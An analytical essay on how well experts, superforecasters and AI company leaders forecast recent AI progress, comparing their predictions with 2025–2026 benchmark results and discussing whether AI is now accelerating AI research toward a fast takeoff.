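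Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than the individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Extending a trend also cannot foresee a takeoff, because it fails once the pace changes, which is when an accurate forecast matters most.

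### LEAP against events

LEAP's forecasts are much newer, and events overtook several of them within months. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared his own and other people's forecasts with what happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, supplies several of the comparisons below:

| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
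|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems in 2026 | 14% (median LEAP expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Length of software tasks AI completes with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median LEAP expert) | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
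| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves, or helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | 60% by 2040 (LEAP experts) | Apparent solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 |

The miss on LiveCodeBench Pro was larger than it looks, because the median expert had forecast 33% for the end of 2030, and AI reached that score about five years early. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 even higher, at 53%. The benchmark's problems change over time, so the two scores may come from different sets of problems, but both are far above 14%.

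The experts' forecasts of time horizons were closer, although the Forecasting Research Institute notes that AI came within half an hour of their median with more than seven months of the year remaining. Todd had predicted 6 hours, and in October he thought this was on track.

METR's latest results suggest that the forecasters' errors are concentrated in tasks where a computer can check the answer. LEAP's worst misses were on two such kinds of task, code and maths. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented new tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially on a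 set of tasks that now includes much longer and more open-ended ones. But models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The results so far do not refute the panelists who doubted that AI would soon have good research judgement.

Equal proportional increases in the time horizon also don't always represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human working time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks hardly get harder for AI as they get longer. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both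 are tenfold increases. According to the UK Government Office for Science, the 50% time horizon doubled about seven and a half times between March 2024 and February 2026, starting from 4 minutes. Nearly three of those doublings fell within the easier range, so some of the apparent speed of progress came from how little task difficulty rises there. This doesn't account for the progress beyond 30 minutes, because Fithian found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time outside the easier range.

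### A good score for a bad surprise

The Millennium Prize problems are seven problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that in September 2026 AI appears to have solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

Given that result, LEAP's 60% by 2040 gets a Brier score of 0.16, which is respectable, while Todd's 7% by December 2027 gets 0.86, which is very poor. But one person could easily have thought a solution likely by 2040 and unlikely within two years. The score for the 2040 forecast does not reflect that the event came about 14 years before the deadline. Testing whether forecasters understood the pace requires asking for probabilities by several dates and scoring them all. This matters especially for takeoff, where the disagreement is about timing.

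AI researchers who were not on LEAP's panel did worse. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 of them, whose median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress in maths. When he did so in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

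### Who came closest

Todd ranked several groups on how well they had anticipated the 18 months before October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

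"AI 2027" was also among the more accurate forecasts, though it predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. They got this figure by grouping similar predictions and averaging the groups. When they counted each prediction separately, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. By July they thought 75% was more accurate, and Todd gives a range of 70–90%. The scenario underestimated revenue, predicting that the biggest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

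Todd gives two reasons for his own misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend held. He also misread low benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% would be to 20%, not 12%. A forecaster who adds a few points a year to a low score will be far behind when the score reaches the middle of the scale.

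Todd's ranking is informative about direction but is only a rough measure of skill. The groups did not all answer the same questions at the same time, and company leaders mostly make public statements rather than forecasts with probabilities. Leaders also know about models that nobody outside their companies has seen, which helps them forecast six months ahead but helps much less in judging whether progress will compound over three years. Researchers also build benchmarks from tasks that current models fail, not from a random sample of questions about AI, so there is more room for results to be surprisingly high than surprisingly low.

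The optimists were not right about everything either. Todd predicted that frontier AI companies would reach $225 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, a figure he thinks may prove too high. He and most other forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none. The slower cluster, which expects AI to spread gradually regardless of what the models can do, has been right on that point so far.

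### Has the research itself sped up?

Benchmark forecasts are about how capable AI will be by a certain date, while the takeoff debate is about whether progress will speed up because AI is doing the research. The most detailed running forecast on that question comes from the AI Futures Project, whose members have published updates through 2026 that show why they changed their forecasts each time.

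The first milestone the AI Futures Project tracks is an "automated coder", an AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Because of new measurements from METR, Kokotajlo now thought the time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and Lifland thought it was doubling every 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a single model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

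By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had grown unhappy with this method because nobody knows which time horizon would amount to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. They preferred to estimate how much AI speeds up a company's software engineers, measure how long that gain takes to double, and extend the trend. An engineer who works 1.5 times as fast with AI has a gain of 0.5, and after one doubling works twice as fast as without AI. Their forecast dates barely changed under the new approach.

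The next change, in November, was much larger. Lifland and colleagues brought their forecasts forward mainly because of METR's findings at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index combining many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate, which is the figure Lifland and colleagues use.

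By their reckoning, this puts reality five months ahead of "AI 2027" on acceleration, although it was behind the scenario on most other measures. Both can be true because the scenario's other predictions cover general progress since early 2025, while METR measured one company over the latest year. But the mismatch could also mean that METR's estimate is too high, or that acceleration at Anthropic has not yet shown up in public products and benchmarks.

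Lifland and colleagues also reran their own model, keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027, earlier than any of their simpler extrapolations. But such a speed-up had been rare in the model's original runs. The runs they kept are a good guide if it was rare because the model's settings were slightly off, but they may be no better than the rest if it was rare because the model leaves out something important. They looked into why it was rare and reached no strong conclusions.

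### Why a doubling could mean a tenfold speed-up

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and saw only the redacted version, drew an even stronger conclusion. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made the researchers far more than twice as fast.

AI progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. Suppose each used to supply half of it. If the growth of computing power stays the same and the total doubles, algorithms have to supply three times as much as before. Better algorithms, in turn, come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. In the simple formula Cotra uses, with both equally important,

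pace of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments).

Tripling the left-hand side with the same computing power requires nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four- to ninefold, which she raises to about tenfold because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

The agreement between ten and twelve is weaker evidence than it seems. The same doubling requires a much larger gain if labour matters less than computing power, and a smaller one if it matters more. Staff can be badly wrong when they report their own productivity. The argument also starts from METR's doubling, which falls to a factor of 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models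 to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR's other statements are more restrained. In its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI R&D, but was uncertain about this. But Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This matters for the sceptics' case because many experts in earlier studies expected computing power or data to be a bottleneck.

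### From missed benchmarks to takeoff

Forecasters who expected AI to level off by 2026 have lost a good deal of credibility, while those who expect an explosion have gained much less. Suppose a reader began with equal confidence in an early plateau, steady progress and an explosion, and these views had given a 2%, 30% and 40% chance, respectively, to a FrontierMath score above 90% by September 2026. After seeing the score, the reader should give the plateau about 3%, steady progress 42% and an explosion 56%. The result nearly rules out the plateau but barely separates the other two views, because both predicted rapid gains on maths. CSET's workshop participants had expected this sort of trouble with evidence.

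A missed forecast also doesn't imply acceleration. If someone expects a quantity to double every seven months and it doubles every four, the forecast will fall further behind each year even though the doubling time never changes. Some of the errors Todd describes in his own forecasts are of this kind.

Separately, Epoch AI compared four measures of AI progress with a straight-line trend from 2023 onwards and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Across those three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as older models. A new technique could cause a one-time change like this without any feedback loop. But several curves that keep getting steeper also fitted individual measures well, so the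 data can't yet show whether the pace rose once or keeps rising.

METR's finding is stronger evidence for the feedback loop than any benchmark, because METR tried to estimate how much of the acceleration AI had caused. But the estimate covers only one company, and an intelligence explosion requires the speed-up to keep growing. Another year of measurements at several companies would help more than another solved benchmark. A rise in AI's contribution to the pace from 1.7-fold to threefold would support the fast cluster, because a single step up in pace would not explain it. If the contribution stayed at 1.7-fold while AI took over more of the work, the result would support those who expect bottlenecks.

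### Do the most accurate forecasters expect a fast takeoff?

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the accuracy of participants in the 2022 tournament on the 38 answered questions with their estimates of long-term risks, including those from AI. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The result is indirectly relevant to whether people with good short-range records agree about takeoff. If they did, governments could give their views more weight.

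That test was about catastrophe, not takeoff speed, and only a minority of the questions concerned AI. A forecaster could be excellent on AI benchmarks and poor on hydrogen prices, and the overall score would not show the difference. No published study appears to have compared short-range accuracy with views on takeoff speed. The Forecasting Research Institute has said it wants to identify LEAP's most accurate forecasters on questions like the LiveCodeBench one and see what they believe about other topics. More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%.

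A study of LEAP would have to separate skill from optimism, a problem that the tournament partly avoided. If half of a panel always predicted fast progress, the other half always predicted slow progress, and nobody had any skill, two years of unexpectedly fast progress would still put the fast half at the top of the ranking. The "most accurate" forecasters would then be the ones who expect a fast takeoff, although the ranking had only sorted people by temperament. The researcher therefore needs questions on which optimists can score badly, as they did on carbon capture. LEAP already includes questions on hiring, company valuations and robots as well as benchmarks, and a forecaster who did well on all of these would be worth listening to about takeoff.
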